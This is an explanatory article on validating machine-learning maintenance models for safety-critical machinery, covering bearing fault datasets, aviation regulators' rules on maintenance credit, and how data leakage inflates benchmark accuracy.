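# Validating machine-learning models for safety-critical industrial maintenance

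## What maintenance models predict and how their outputs lead to action

A maintenance model is a machine-learning model that uses sensor data from a machine to produce an output that people use to decide whether to inspect the machine, repair it or keep it running. Sensors on aircraft, power plants, railways and process equipment can supply this data, which includes signals such as vibration, temperature, pressure and oil condition. Validating a model means finding out whether it is good enough for the decision people will base on it. This is hard for safety-critical machines because operators work to prevent the failures that the model has to detect, so there are few real examples for training or testing.

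Most of the examples below come from rolling bearings, which hold a turning shaft in place. A bearing has an inner ring and an outer ring (the races), balls or rollers between them, and a cage that keeps the balls or rollers apart. Several laboratories have run bearings until they wore out and published the recordings, which many papers on maintenance models use.

### Scheduled, condition-based and predictive maintenance

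The simplest policy is to run a machine until it breaks and then repair it. This suits cheap equipment whose failure hurts nobody. Apeiranthitis, Drosos and colleagues (2026), in *From Corrective and Preventive Maintenance to Prognostics*, put this corrective maintenance at roughly 40–50% of maintenance activity in many industries.

Scheduled maintenance inspects or replaces parts at fixed intervals of calendar time or operating hours, regardless of their condition. A gearbox might be overhauled every 2,000 hours, for example. Under condition-based maintenance, it would be overhauled when a measurement such as vibration crosses a preset limit. Predictive maintenance adds a model that forecasts failure, so the overhaul could be done shortly before the gearbox is predicted to fail. These terms are used loosely, and *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025)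 treats condition-based and predictive maintenance as one category.

Much of the appeal of predictive maintenance is financial. Maintenance accounts for up to 20% of an aircraft operator's direct operating cost, according to *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from the German Aerospace Center, Airbus and Delta Air Lines. Most scheduled inspections find no defect. Safety is another reason to avoid unnecessary work. NASA warns in its maintenance guidance that such work can make a failure more likely. WBDG, an online guide for building engineers, still recommends fixed intervals where parts wear, corrode or fatigue, or where reliability clearly falls with age.

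Meissner and colleagues explain that a manual inspection is worth doing only if the inspector can reliably detect the weakening of the part, a limit for that weakening can be defined, and enough time remains between the first detectable sign and the failure. A model that replaces manual inspection has to meet the same conditions. Regulators use the term "maintenance credit" for approval to rely on monitoring in this way.

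### Anomaly scores, fault classes and remaining life

An anomaly score measures how far the current data depart from normal. *TPA-AD* (2026) describes a method for computing one and applies it to bearing recordings from the University of Cincinnati. The score showed isolated peaks well before the overall vibration energy rose permanently, as an early warning should. An older method, the one-class support vector machine, gave high scores through almost the whole test, so no threshold could separate the healthy period from the damaged one. The paper treats even its own method's score as a guide to the trend, not as sufficient grounds for declaring a failure.

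A fault class is a label from a fixed list. *From Noise to Prognosis* (2026) uses Case Western Reserve University recordings of a healthy bearing and of bearings with damage to the inner race, a ball or the outer race. Experimenters introduced the damage in sizes of 0.007, 0.014 and 0.021 inches (about 0.2 to 0.5 mm). A classifier trained on these four conditions has no label for a cracked cage. It will give a bearing with that fault one of the four labels unless its designers add a way to reject unfamiliar data.

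Remaining useful life is the operating time left before a part can no longer do its job. That point can be hard to define. *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models* (2025) notes that in the Pronostia bearing tests, a bearing's life ends when its vibration passes 20 g, twenty times the acceleration of gravity. A prediction of three hours left therefore means three hours until the vibration passes this chosen limit, not until the bearing breaks. Some models instead estimate the probability of failure within a set window, such as the next 24 hours.

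### How a model is trained

Mousaei Shir-Mohammad, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation*, trained a remaining-life model on 12 of the 15 bearings in XJTU-SY, a public data set. Two vibration sensors had recorded each bearing for 1.28 seconds every minute until the vibration became severe. The researchers cut the recordings into short windows and computed features from each window, such as the overall strength of the vibration and how spiky it is. Each window then needs a label, the answer that the model should give. Because the recordings run to the end, the answer is known in hindsight. The usual label is the fraction of the run still to come:

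R = 1 − t/T

where t is the time so far and T is the length of the whole run. A bearing that lasted 100 hours gets the label 0.6 at hour 40.

During training, the model predicts a value for each window, and a program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average squared gap between predictions and labels. The program repeats this process over the data many times. A fault classifier learns in much the same way from examples of each fault. Many anomaly detectors need only healthy data, which is a large advantage where failures are rare.

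The label is itself a modelling choice. The label above falls steadily from the first minute, but vibration often stays nearly flat for much of a bearing's life and then climbs fast. The model therefore has to predict decline before the signal shows any. Mousaei Shir-Mohammad and colleagues replaced the straight line with a three-stage curve fitted to the vibration. On three failed bearings from Cincinnati, the curve followed the vibration trend more closely than the best straight line, with errors 3.6% to 18.2% lower, although three runs were too few to rule out chance. However, a model trained on this label outputs a state of degradation between 0 and 1, which a planner cannot read as hours.

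### From sensor to repair

One of the Cincinnati tests shows the whole path of a signal. Sacerdoti, Strozzi and Secchi (2023), in *A Comparison of Signal Analysis Techniques for the Diagnostics of the IMS*, analysed its data with classical formulas instead of machine learning, so each step is easy to see. Four bearings turned on one shaft at 2,000 revolutions per minute for 34.5 days under a load of about 2.7 tonnes.

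**Sensor.** Accelerometers on the bearing housings recorded for one second at a time, usually every ten minutes, taking 20,480 readings each time. The 2,156 recordings total 36 minutes, less than 0.1% of the run.

Kurtosis is a feature that measures how spiky a signal is. It is calculated by raising each reading's distance from the average to the fourth power, averaging the results and dividing by the fourth power of the standard deviation. Random vibration from a healthy bearing gives a value near 3. A chipped race causes a knock each time a roller passes over the chip, and the fourth power makes a few hard knocks dominate the result. On two of the four bearings, kurtosis rose from about 3 to more than 70.

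**Model output and threshold.** A simple system compares one feature, such as kurtosis, with a limit. A machine-learning model combines many features into one output and compares that with a limit. *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on monitoring the vibration of large helicopters, allows for both. It also covers limits learnt for an individual helicopter and rules that react to a trend or a sudden jump. If approval depends on a machine-learned detector, its performance must be demonstrated just as a plain threshold's would be.

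An **alert** is any indication the system raises when the output meets the alerting criteria. EASA suggests a red alert when someone must verify and correct the problem before the next flight, an amber alert when flying may continue for a set time, and an advisory level for planning.

**Investigation.** An analyst now has to find out what is wrong, and the geometry of the bearing helps. Damage on the outer race produces knocks at the rate

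f = (n · s / 2) · (1 − (d/D) · cos φ)

where n is the number of rollers in a row, s the shaft speed in turns per second, d the roller diameter, D the diameter of the circle on which the rollers sit, and φ the angle of contact. With 16 rollers, 33.3 turns a second, 8.4 mm, 71.5 mm and 15.17 degrees, the result is 236 knocks a second. Inner-race damage on the same bearing gives 297. The better of the techniques that Sacerdoti and colleagues compared picked out the right parts: the inner race on bearing 3, and a roller and the outer race on bearing 4.

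**Alarm and repair.** If the investigation shows that the machine needs specific work, the alert becomes an alarm. If not, EASA calls it a false alert, and no repair follows. What the mechanics find when they open the machine is also evidence of whether the alarm was right.

EASA treats everything from recording the signal to correcting the part as one end-to-end process, so testing the model alone covers only the middle of that process.

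### The time line of a fault

Damage begins, perhaps as a tiny crack. After a while it becomes detectable, and later it becomes dangerous. A part with damage that will lead to failure unless someone corrects it is in a state of incipient failure. The prognostic interval is the shortest demonstrated safe operating time between the detectable point and the unsafe one. Other industries speak of the P-F interval, from potential to functional failure, a term that also appears in ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of wind turbines*. For the two damaged bearings at Cincinnati, the time line looked like this:

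| Event | Bearing 4 | Bearing 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage begins | unknown | unknown |
| Kurtosis passes 70 | day 28 | day 31 |
| Test stops | day 35 | day 35 |
| Warning time | about 7 days | about 4 days |

The experimenters stopped the test when metal debris on a magnetic plug passed a set amount, so nobody knows how much longer the bearings would have lasted. The length of warning still differed by almost a factor of two between two bearings of the same type, on the same shaft and under the same load.

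A missed detection is damage that the model either never flags or flags too late for anyone to act. A false alarm is an alarm that leads to unnecessary maintenance, typically because no damage had begun. Lowering the alert limit gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. A feature that climbs from 3 to 70 leaves plenty of room to set a good limit, but many features leave less.

Detecting damage is of little use if there is too little time left to act. If an engineer reviews the data once a week, the damage on bearing 3 could become obvious the day after one review and the test could end before the next, even though the kurtosis values were correct throughout. A daily review would give the engineer three or four chances to see the damage. The warning time has to cover the full interval between reviews, then the investigation, the delivery of parts and the repair. According to Reliabilityweb's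 *RCM on condition task interval determination*, a trade source, the conventional rule is to set the time between checks to half the P-F interval (the time from when a developing failure becomes detectable to when the equipment fails), which leaves at least half of that interval for acting.

Warning time also depends on what the sensor measures. In an illustration from Maintenance World, another trade source, vibration reveals a failing bearing about six months before failure, ultrasound three months and heat one month. The signal does not always grow steadily. *A procedure for assessing of machine health index data prediction quality* (2025) describes a Cincinnati bearing whose vibration rose with the first surface defect, fell as the rollers smoothed the defect's edges, and rose again as the damage spread. An operator could have mistaken the drop for recovery.

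The European rule for helicopters, EASA's *CS 29.1465 Vibration Health Monitoring* (2022), requires a reliable means of "early detection". After an accident, investigators recommended that EASA also require analysis of vibration data in near real time. However, EASA considers it very difficult to make vibration monitoring reliable enough to be the basis for telling a pilot to land immediately, and it expects the design of the mechanical parts to prevent failures that would require such a landing.

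### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification checks that developers built a system as specified, while validation checks that the system is fit for its intended use. Suppose a specification calls for an alert whenever kurtosis passes 10. To verify the software, a tester feeds it known signals and confirms that the alert appears when it should. Validation requires showing that an alert at 10 finds real damage on the helicopter early enough to act and despite the noise from its other gears. The software can pass verification even if that limit is useless in flight. Assurance is justified confidence that the whole arrangement is safe enough, including the sensors, the people who read the alerts and any inspections kept as a backup.

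Meissner and colleagues describe two obstacles to validation. Developers cannot plant real faults in a safety-critical system in service to measure the detection rate, and they want to justify a longer inspection interval without waiting for that interval to pass. Developers therefore typically assume that a model that predicts some related cases well will also predict well beyond the data they have. Much of the work of validation goes into justifying this assumption.

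Machine-learning papers use the word "validation" differently. Mousaei Shir-Mohammad and colleagues set aside a random 20% of their development windows as "validation" data, which they used to decide when to stop training and how to combine two models. They call this split optimistic because neighbouring windows from one bearing are much alike, and they base their main result on three bearings that they kept out of development. *From Noise to Prognosis* uses "experimental validation" to mean a trial on benchmark recordings. Validation in either sense does not show that a model is fit for maintaining a particular machine.

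### Who controls what

The manufacturer designs the machine and writes its maintenance instructions. In aviation, it holds the type certificate (the approval of the design) and usually knows best how the parts fail. The model supplier controls the algorithm and its training data. The supplier may be the manufacturer or a specialist such as GPMS International, which makes helicopter monitoring systems. EASA's *CRD 2022-03* includes GPMS's comments on the draft helicopter guidance.

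The operator runs the machine, collects the data and responds to alerts. An aircraft owner may hire an approved organisation to do the repairs but still has to make sure the aircraft is airworthy. The regulator decides what evidence is enough and approves the model's use.

Under EASA's guidance, the company applying for approval sets the alerting criteria, the longest permitted review interval and the instructions for handling each alert, and the operator must follow them. Some settings need input from both sides. UK CAA's *AMC1 SPA.HOFO.155 Vibration health monitoring (VHM) system*, guidance for offshore helicopter flights, has the type-certificate holder help decide how often and in which phases of flight the system measures. Once the system is in service, EASA makes the approval holder responsible for giving operators expert help in interpreting their data, though another qualified organisation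 may provide that help under a formal agreement.

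## How the use of a model sets the evidence it needs

How much evidence a maintenance model needs depends on what happens when it is wrong, and that depends on which other checks would still find the damage. Rajamani's *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* gives a simple example from aircraft engines. (IVHM, integrated vehicle health management, is an industry term for this kind of monitoring.) Failing bearings shed metal into the oil, where magnetic plugs collect it, and a mechanic inspects the plugs every 100 flight hours. The manufacturer then adds a sensor that estimates the debris in the flowing oil and raises an alert above a set limit. If the mechanic still inspects the plugs every 100 hours, the sensor only adds a warning. If the manufacturer decides that the sensor justifies an interval of 500 hours, the operator skips four out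 of five inspections, and those skipped inspections are the maintenance credit.

A hypothetical example shows how the credit affects the risk. Suppose the sensor misses 10% of failing bearings, and the plugs always show metal during the last 150 hours before a bearing seizes. If a mechanic inspects the plugs every 100 hours, at least one inspection falls within that period and catches any bearing the sensor missed. Inspections every 500 hours catch only 30% of the missed bearings (150/500). The other 70%, which make up 7% of all failing bearings, seize without warning. The sensor is the same, but the engine's safety now depends on its miss rate, which hardly mattered when inspections were more frequent.

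A designer may also build monitoring into a new engine from the start, leaving no older inspection to compare it with. Rajamani calls this an airworthiness credit, because nobody can count the inspections saved. The safety problem is the same, since people rely on the monitoring either way.

### Three uses in EASA's helicopter guidance

AMC1 29.1465, the part of EASA's 2024 guidance that deals with approving vibration monitoring on large helicopters, separates three uses:

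| Use | Protection if the monitoring fails | Evidence on detection before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Supplementary information | Existing inspections and design measures, unchanged | None under the vibration-monitoring rule |
| Support for an operational rule | The same inspections and measures | A reasoned case, usually from indirect evidence |
| Credit | Whatever independent checks remain, if any | Fault tests or directly applicable service experience |

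A system that gives supplementary information still needs approval as equipment on the helicopter, and it must not significantly interfere with flying or maintenance. EASA also requires the system's documents to state its approved purposes, specify that it brings no safety benefit, and ensure that it does not replace any existing airworthiness task, even partly.

The operational rule covers riskier flights, such as those to offshore platforms. The helicopter is airworthy without the monitoring, but the rule requires it as an extra chance to catch damage early. EASA does not expect fault tests for this use. A company can instead cite the technique's record on other machines, or model how the damage would change the vibration. It may even get approval without alert limits for some components, if experience has shown that limits set without real data are unreliable. It then has to confirm the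 system's performance in service.

An operator takes credit for monitoring when relying on it to make a dangerous failure of the rotor drive less likely, to complement or replace an inspection or a flight-manual procedure, or to guard against fatigue cracks. For these uses, EASA expects direct evidence, and the suggested number of tests rises with the severity of the failure.

Some of that evidence may already exist. To set the old inspection interval, the manufacturer had to learn how fast the damage grows, and that rate is the same whether a mechanic or a model detects the damage. EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-03* (2024) records that Airbus Helicopters made this argument in the consultation on the draft. The company feared that monitoring would face heavier testing than a manual inspection for the same failure. EASA partly agreed, and the final text lets companies use established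 methods to show how a failure progresses.

The classification applies to each use of a system separately. One set of sensors can qualify for credit on a gearbox bearing but supply only supplementary information about a tail-rotor shaft. The same holds for the software. If a company leaves a machine-learned detector out of its performance demonstration, EASA treats it as a supplementary feature. Nobody may rely on it for credit, alone or with approved indicators, or use it to decide how to handle an alert. For example, an analyst who closes an alert because an unvalidated anomaly score looks normal would break this rule.

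### From the severity of a failure to a safety objective

For a credit, EASA also limits how often the monitoring system itself may fail. The company works out the limit in steps.

The company starts with the **severity of the undetected failure**. It lists the kinds of damage the system has to find and asks what each would lead to if nobody noticed. A catastrophic failure usually means the loss of the helicopter with deaths on board. A hazardous one greatly reduces the safety margin and may kill or seriously injure a few people. A major one is less severe but still significant. If the company claims no relief, severity alone sets the objective.

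Independent mitigating actions can relax the evidence requirement. These are inspections or other monitors that work without the vibration system, such as a check of the magnetic plugs. They must give at least one opportunity to find the damage after it has become clearly detectable by that method and before the part fails. Two or more opportunities count as extended mitigation and relax the requirement further. The company has to support the claimed detection ability with service data or tests.

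A low **probability of the preceding damage**, meaning the damage that leads to the failure, can also relax the requirement because the monitoring has less to detect. The company must show that such damage begins no more than once in 100,000 flight hours (1E-05 per flight hour) for a catastrophic failure, 1E-04 for a hazardous one and 1E-03 for a major one. A service record from the same design gives high confidence in the figure, and one from similar designs gives less. Even a good record can mislead if operators used to replace the part at short intervals, because few parts grew old enough to crack. More may crack once monitoring allows longer intervals.

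The relief puts the application into one of three cases, with Case 1 the strictest. Case and severity together give two objectives. One is a maximum failure rate for the monitoring system. The other is a design assurance level, a letter that fixes how rigorously the developers must specify, build and check the system, with A the most demanding. EASA works through these examples:

| Undetected failure | Relief that the company can show | Case | Maximum rate per flight hour | Level |
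|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Minimum mitigating actions | 2 | 1E-05 | C |
| Hazardous | Extended actions, or minimum actions plus rare damage | 3 | 1E-04 | C |
| Catastrophic | Damage at 1E-04, judged from similar designs | 1 | 1E-09 | A |
| Catastrophic | Damage at 1E-04, from directly applicable data or with mitigating actions added | 2 | 1E-07 | B |

In the third row, the company has shown some relief, but the damage is ten times more frequent than the required 1E-05. The application therefore stays in Case 1, which permits one failure in a billion flight hours. However, EASA allows some negotiation. If the damage frequency were 1E-05, the objective would be 1E-07, so a company that exceeds the required frequency by a factor of ten may propose an objective ten times stricter, 1E-08. By the same reasoning, it may propose 1E-06 in the fourth row.

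A thousand helicopters each flying 500 hours a year would need 2,000 years to log a billion hours, so nobody can confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours by watching the fleet. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the components.

EASA's draft asked companies to show that damage leading to a catastrophic failure begins no more often than 1E-07 per flight hour. The helicopter maker Leonardo pointed out that if the monitoring system also fails at 1E-07, the chance of both together is 1E-14, which is 100,000 times rarer than the 1E-09 that aviation normally requires for a catastrophic event. With damage at 1E-05, the combined chance is 1E-12, still a thousand times rarer than required. EASA accepted the change to 1E-05. Airbus had warned that the draft objectives would force manufacturers to duplicate or even triple the monitoring equipment, and that manufacturers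 would then not install it at all.

Multiplying the two rates is only a rough guide. It assumes that the damage and the monitoring fault have no common cause, and it ignores how long a fault stays hidden. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and each failure goes unnoticed for 100 hours, the sensor is not working for one hour in every thousand. EASA's objectives therefore explicitly cover faults that stay hidden long enough for at least one chance of detection to be missed.

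### What the objectives leave out

EASA applies objectives such as 1E-05 per flight hour to loss or malfunction of the monitoring system, for example a recording that silently stops or a corrupted data file. This objective does not mean that the model may miss one fault in 100,000. A model that runs as designed but scores a cracked gear as healthy has not malfunctioned in this sense, so a system could meet an objective of 1E-09 even if its model missed one cracked gear in ten.

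The draft was less clear about this. Airbus Helicopters objected that it mixed equipment failures, which engineers analyse with fault trees, with detection performance, which they must demonstrate by other means. EASA agreed and deleted the relevant note. It also accepted Airbus's point that a few tests cannot establish a probability of detection. In the final guidance, the likelihood of detection is a qualitative judgement that the company must support separately with its direct evidence.

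If the design assurance level is stricter than C, the company may not rely solely on computers without aviation qualification, such as ordinary office computers or cloud servers, to process the data or decide on an alert, unless it adds an adequate independent check. A credit against a catastrophic failure can therefore require a supplier to rebuild the system around a model even if the model itself stays the same.

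### The FAA's approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looks at the operator as well as the equipment. Its advisory circular AC 43-218, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022, editorial update December 2025), is non-binding guidance. The holder of the design approval first gets the monitoring system certified for credit. The operator then needs its own authorization, known as D302, and has to give at least 90 days' notice before using the system for credit.

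An operator makes an airworthiness determination when it uses only data from a certified system to decide whether an aircraft system is safe to operate. For example, the operator might use sensor data to confirm that a system works, instead of having a mechanic open a panel and test it. The person who makes the determination needs a mechanic's or repairman's certificate.

The evidence depends on what the FAA calls the root system, the aircraft system that benefits from the monitoring. Certification starts with that system's criticality, which also affects the rules for data transmission, security and analysis. If the monitoring fulfils a regulatory requirement, such as a mandatory airworthiness limitation, the criticality defaults to "Critical".

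The operator has to write the intended use of the data into its maintenance programme and train its staff to know when the monitoring counts for credit. It also needs a plan for missing data, which may mean going back to the manual task.

An operator needs no authorization for tasks that it has set for itself and that do not affect airworthiness. It may also act before an approved limit is reached. For example, if the manufacturer's alert for a worn brake comes at 2% wear remaining, the operator may remove the brake at 5% to avoid a more expensive repair, and an error in that early warning costs money. The FAA allows operators to relax an approved alert level only for systems certified for credit.

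The FAA does not allow monitoring to replace a Required Inspection Item, however much evidence supports the monitoring. These items are inspections of maintenance work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly, and an authorised person who did not do the work must carry them out.

Airlines face a further limit in MSG-3, the industry method for drawing up an aeroplane's maintenance schedule. *Digital Twin-based IVHM for Predictive Maintenance*, by Norcaro, Cumbo and colleagues at the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, explains that the 2022 revision of MSG-3 allows three outcomes for a scheduled task: the task stays, monitoring replaces it, or the two continue together as a hybrid, like the sensor with a plug inspection every 500 hours. These options apply only to non-safety tasks, though according to the paper the industry hopes to extend them to safety-critical systems by 2030. EASA's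 helicopter guidance already goes further in principle, because it describes credit even where the undetected failure would be catastrophic.

### What the SAE standards add

*A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP5987B), from the engineering standards body SAE International, gave applicants a procedure for engines. It filled a gap in the guidance on ground-based equipment and turned the process into a checklist. In May 2025, SAE published *SAE ARP7122*, which extends the process to any health-monitoring function on an aircraft and includes examples of credits that regulators have approved. SAE cancelled ARP5987B in April 2026.

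According to Rajamani, who has long worked on SAE's committees, ARP7122 reduces the main design problems to nine questions. One concerns the justification for using monitoring. Six cover the design, including the criteria for success, and the measures that protect the aircraft if the monitoring fails, and the last two cover documentation, maintenance and continued validation. He describes the standard as a roadmap that relies on existing rules for software and safety analysis.

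SAE International states that ARP5987B does not answer the question "how much mitigation and evidence are enough?", and ARP7122 has almost the same sentence. The applicant and the regulator agree on the criticality and the mitigation. This is reasonable for a process that has to cover both a tyre-pressure sensor and an engine bearing, but an applicant can work through all nine questions and still not know whether the evidence will be accepted. EASA's tables do give a helicopter company a specific figure to discuss.

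A companion standard, SAE International's *Validation and Verification of Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems* (2024), requires users to determine what they are using the monitoring for, and how critical that use is, before they can validate the system.

### Is an advisory model low-risk because a person decides?

Suppliers often describe a model as advisory, meaning that it raises an alert and a qualified person decides what to do. If all scheduled inspections continue as before, a fault the model misses leaves the machine no less safe than it would be without the model. A false alert has to be investigated. Each fault the model finds early is a gain, so requiring extensive evidence could keep a useful tool off the machines that need it.

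The supplier GPMS made this case to EASA, saying that current systems can give more than 50 hours' warning of mechanical problems and that stricter approval would raise costs until an operator with five helicopters could not afford a system. According to GPMS, earlier attempts to win credits, notably at Sikorsky, had cost millions and extended overhaul intervals only minimally. GPMS also called the compulsory statement that advisory systems bring no safety benefit "a falsity". EASA did not accept the comment and kept the statement, but it confirmed that purely advisory systems remain acceptable and do not have to follow the new guidance.

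The argument is weak because a person decides only what to do about alerts. When the model misses a fault, it raises no alert, and the machine is protected only by scheduled inspections. The argument therefore holds only while those inspections stay as thorough as they were before the model was introduced.

The way a model is used can change without anyone approving it. A mechanic with too many aircraft and too little time will look hardest at those with alerts. After a year in which every aircraft without an alert proved sound, inspections of such aircraft get shorter, although the mechanic still signs for them. A planner who has to postpone one inspection picks the aircraft with the lowest anomaly score. In a mixed fleet, staff may treat an aircraft without an approved maintenance credit like one that has it. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they amount to a credit that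 nobody applied for and no evidence supports. This is reasoning about how busy people work, not a finding from an accident or an experiment, but a rough calculation shows how small a change in use is enough to matter.

Suppose that inspectors find 90% of damaged parts, so 10% get through. An operator adds a model that finds 70%. If the model and the inspectors miss parts independently, only 3% now get through (0.3 × 0.1). But if the inspectors then become less careful and find only 60%, 12% get through (0.3 × 0.4), which is worse than without the model. The operator breaks even when the inspectors find two thirds of the damaged parts. If the model and the inspectors tend to miss the same parts, a smaller decline in inspection is enough to cancel the model's benefit.

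Regulators try to prevent this through documents and training. EASA drafted a sentence stating that advisory systems do not replace existing maintenance. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association found it confusing and asked EASA to remove or clarify it. EASA reworded the sentence but refused to delete it. Together with the FAA's training requirement, the sentence forbids operators to replace an inspection on the basis of an advisory model. Neither measure shows whether mechanics still look as carefully as before. An operator could check by tracking how often inspectors find damage on machines that the model had passed as healthy. If that number falls while the model's detections do not rise, the inspections have probably become less thorough.

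An advisory model therefore needs less evidence of its accuracy than a model used for credit, but the operator also needs evidence that the inspections backing it up are still being done in full.

### The statement of intended use

All of these decisions depend on a written statement of what the model is for. For a credit, EASA requires the company to name the monitored parts, their failure modes and severity, the damage and the signal that reveals it, and the kind of credit. Where possible the company adds the extent of the credit, the monitoring approach with any mitigating actions, and the reasons for expecting it to work. The FAA also asks for the specific fleet, the end use of the data and a method for dealing with missing data. A complete statement for an imaginary gearbox bearing might look like this:

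| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Input-shaft bearing of the main gearbox, on one named helicopter type and fleet |
| Failure mode and severity | Flaking of the outer race, leading to seizure; hazardous |
| Detectable sign | Repeated knocks at the outer-race rate in the housing vibration |
| Model output | Anomaly score, with an alert above a fixed limit |
| Decision it informs | Whether to inspect the magnetic plug before the next due date |
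| Kind and extent of credit | Plug inspection postponed from every 25 to every 100 flight hours |
| Reason to expect success | Earlier gearbox tests in which the knocks appeared well before seizure |
| Independent checks that remain | Plug inspection every 100 hours; separate oil-debris warning |
| Longest review interval | 10 flight hours |
| If data are missing | Return to the 25-hour inspection |
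| Responsible person | A certificated engineer in the operator's maintenance organisation |
| Excluded uses | Other bearings; closing alerts from other systems; any longer interval |

For an advisory model, the credit entry is "none", and the excluded uses include skipping, shortening or postponing any existing inspection. If the operator later wants to postpone the plug inspection to 200 hours, the model and its alert limit may stay the same, but the company must reopen the entries on credit and independent checks and show that the evidence still covers them.

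## Offline testing and why benchmark scores overstate performance

After documenting the model's intended use, developers usually first test it offline on old recordings for which they already know the right answer. Papers on bearing diagnosis often report accuracies above 99% in such tests. These scores are weak evidence of how the model will do on the next bearing that fails, mainly because of how researchers divide the recordings between training and testing.

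### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

The most widely used bearing recordings come from Case Western Reserve University. According to *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024), the experimenters burned a small pit into each faulty bearing with electric sparks, fitted the bearing to a motor and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four steady loads, from 0 to 3 horsepower. The experiment used only one pair of healthy bearings. *Advancing machine fault diagnosis* (2025) points out that the university did not create the data set specifically for machine learning.

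A ten-second recording provides little data, so researchers cut each recording into short windows and treat every window as a separate example. *Neural Factorization-based Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2025) uses windows of 1,024 readings, each overlapping the next by half, and sets aside 20% of them for testing. If the test windows are chosen at random, 96% of them share half of their readings with a window that the model trained on, because the chance that both neighbours of a test window are also test windows is only 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

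This is data leakage, in which the training and test data share information that will not be available when the model is in use. It also happens when the two sets of recordings do not overlap. Each bearing and its mounting affect the vibration in their own way, and each faulty Case Western bearing has only one fault, so a model can get the fault right by recognizing the bearing. This does not help in a plant, where the next bearing to fail will be one that was not in the model's training data.

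Some researchers make the test harder by training on some loads and testing on another, but the same bearings still appear in both sets. Rosa and colleagues cite a comparison by Hendriks and colleagues in which accuracy was 95% when the data were divided by load and 53% when they were divided by pit size, which puts different faulty bearings in the training and test sets. Abburi and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 85.8% to 69.5%, with a simple statistical classifier. In both comparisons, the new split also changed the training data, so the second model may have done worse only because it had learned from fewer bearings.

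### A test that keeps the model fixed

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, removed this doubt by training a model once and changing only the test set. They ran this experiment on data sets from Case Western, Paderborn University and the University of Ottawa, but not on the fourth data set in their study, from Hanoi University of Science and Technology.

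The measure is the Macro AUROC, which is the AUROC averaged over the fault types. For one fault type, the AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random recording with the fault than to a random recording without it. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect model gets 100%.

On the Case Western data, they trained a convolutional neural network on just three recordings: an inner-race, an outer-race and a ball fault, all with the same pit size and load. They left out the healthy recordings, because one healthy pair cannot supply both training and test data without leakage. They then tested the network on the same three bearings at the other three loads, and separately on bearings with other pit sizes. They repeated this for all 12 combinations of size and load. With the frequency spectrum as input, the average score was 99.96% on the familiar bearings and 64.34% on the new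 ones. The results for all three data sets, with the same kind of input, were:

| Data set | New bearings | Training bearings, other recordings | Unused part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 64.34% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| Paderborn | 61.25% | 92.27% | 100.00% |
| Ottawa | 90.21% | 94.15% | 100.00% |

Part of the drop to 64.34% may come from pit size, because the new Case Western bearings also had pits of a different size. Nobody can separate the effect of pit size from the effect of new bearings with this data set, because it has only one bearing for each combination of fault type, size and location. Three recordings are also very little training data. When Vieira and colleagues trained on 12 faulty bearings and tuned the models, the network reached 74.51% on new bearings and a random forest, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, reached 85.06%.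 The 99.96% is more worrying than the 64.34%, because it made a model trained on three recordings look almost perfect.

In the Ottawa data, scores on new and familiar bearings differed by only four points. One likely reason is that the experimenters recorded every bearing three times, when it was healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged, so identifying the bearing does not reveal its condition. Another is that only some of the recordings in the leaky test came from training bearings.

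Leakage can also make developers choose the wrong model. Vieira and colleagues simulated bearings with three features that carry real information about damage, plus one feature unique to each bearing. If each of N useful features averages 0 for a healthy bearing and A for a damaged one, with random noise of standard deviation 1, the best possible accuracy is

Φ(A√N / 2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With N = 3 and A = 1.5, the limit is 90.3%. A logistic regression, which weighs all the features together, scored above this limit when the test included training bearings, which is possible only by using the bearings' identities. In that test it also beat a small decision tree. On new bearings the tree did better, provided that the training data included at least four bearings.

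### More bearings, not more recordings

Vieira and colleagues also varied the number of bearings in the training data while keeping the amount of training constant. On the Ottawa data set, for example, they trained a network for 900 passes when it had 24 recordings and 600 when it had 36. On all four data sets, scores on new bearings rose with the number of bearings used for training. An operator with a year of recordings from three bearings therefore has closer to three training examples than to thousands.

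Even without leakage, the average hides large differences between faults. With the alert limit set to catch 90% of cage faults on new Ottawa bearings, the network also flagged 46% of recordings without a cage fault. The equivalent false-alarm rate was below 10% for the other three fault types, but 60% for outer-race faults at Paderborn. In a fleet where almost every bearing is healthy, rates of 46% or 60% would overwhelm analysts with false alerts.

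The flaw is common. Vieira and colleagues cite reviews of studies from 2008 to 2020, which found that 40 of 41 studies using the Case Western data were open to this bias. A later review by Wheat and colleagues found rigorous splits in only 6 of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024. Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split by operating condition such as load, and one did not explain its split. Five of the 18 reported a score of 100%. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were chosen at random, all from one journal, but I see no sign in it that the problem has gone away.

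The creators of the Paderborn data reported 98.3% accuracy even when they used separate bearings for training and testing, and two later papers also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues followed the published splits but could not reproduce these results.

### What laboratory recordings leave out

Even with a clean split between training and test data, benchmark scores can overstate performance because laboratory bearings differ from those in a plant, including in how they are damaged. A spark-eroded pit is a single hole of known size, whereas natural damage starts small and spreads. The Paderborn data include both artificial damage and damage from accelerated wear, and their creators found that models trained on artificial damage did poorly on the wear damage. Vieira and colleagues therefore excluded the artificial damage, which is not possible with the Case Western data because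 all the damage in them is artificial.

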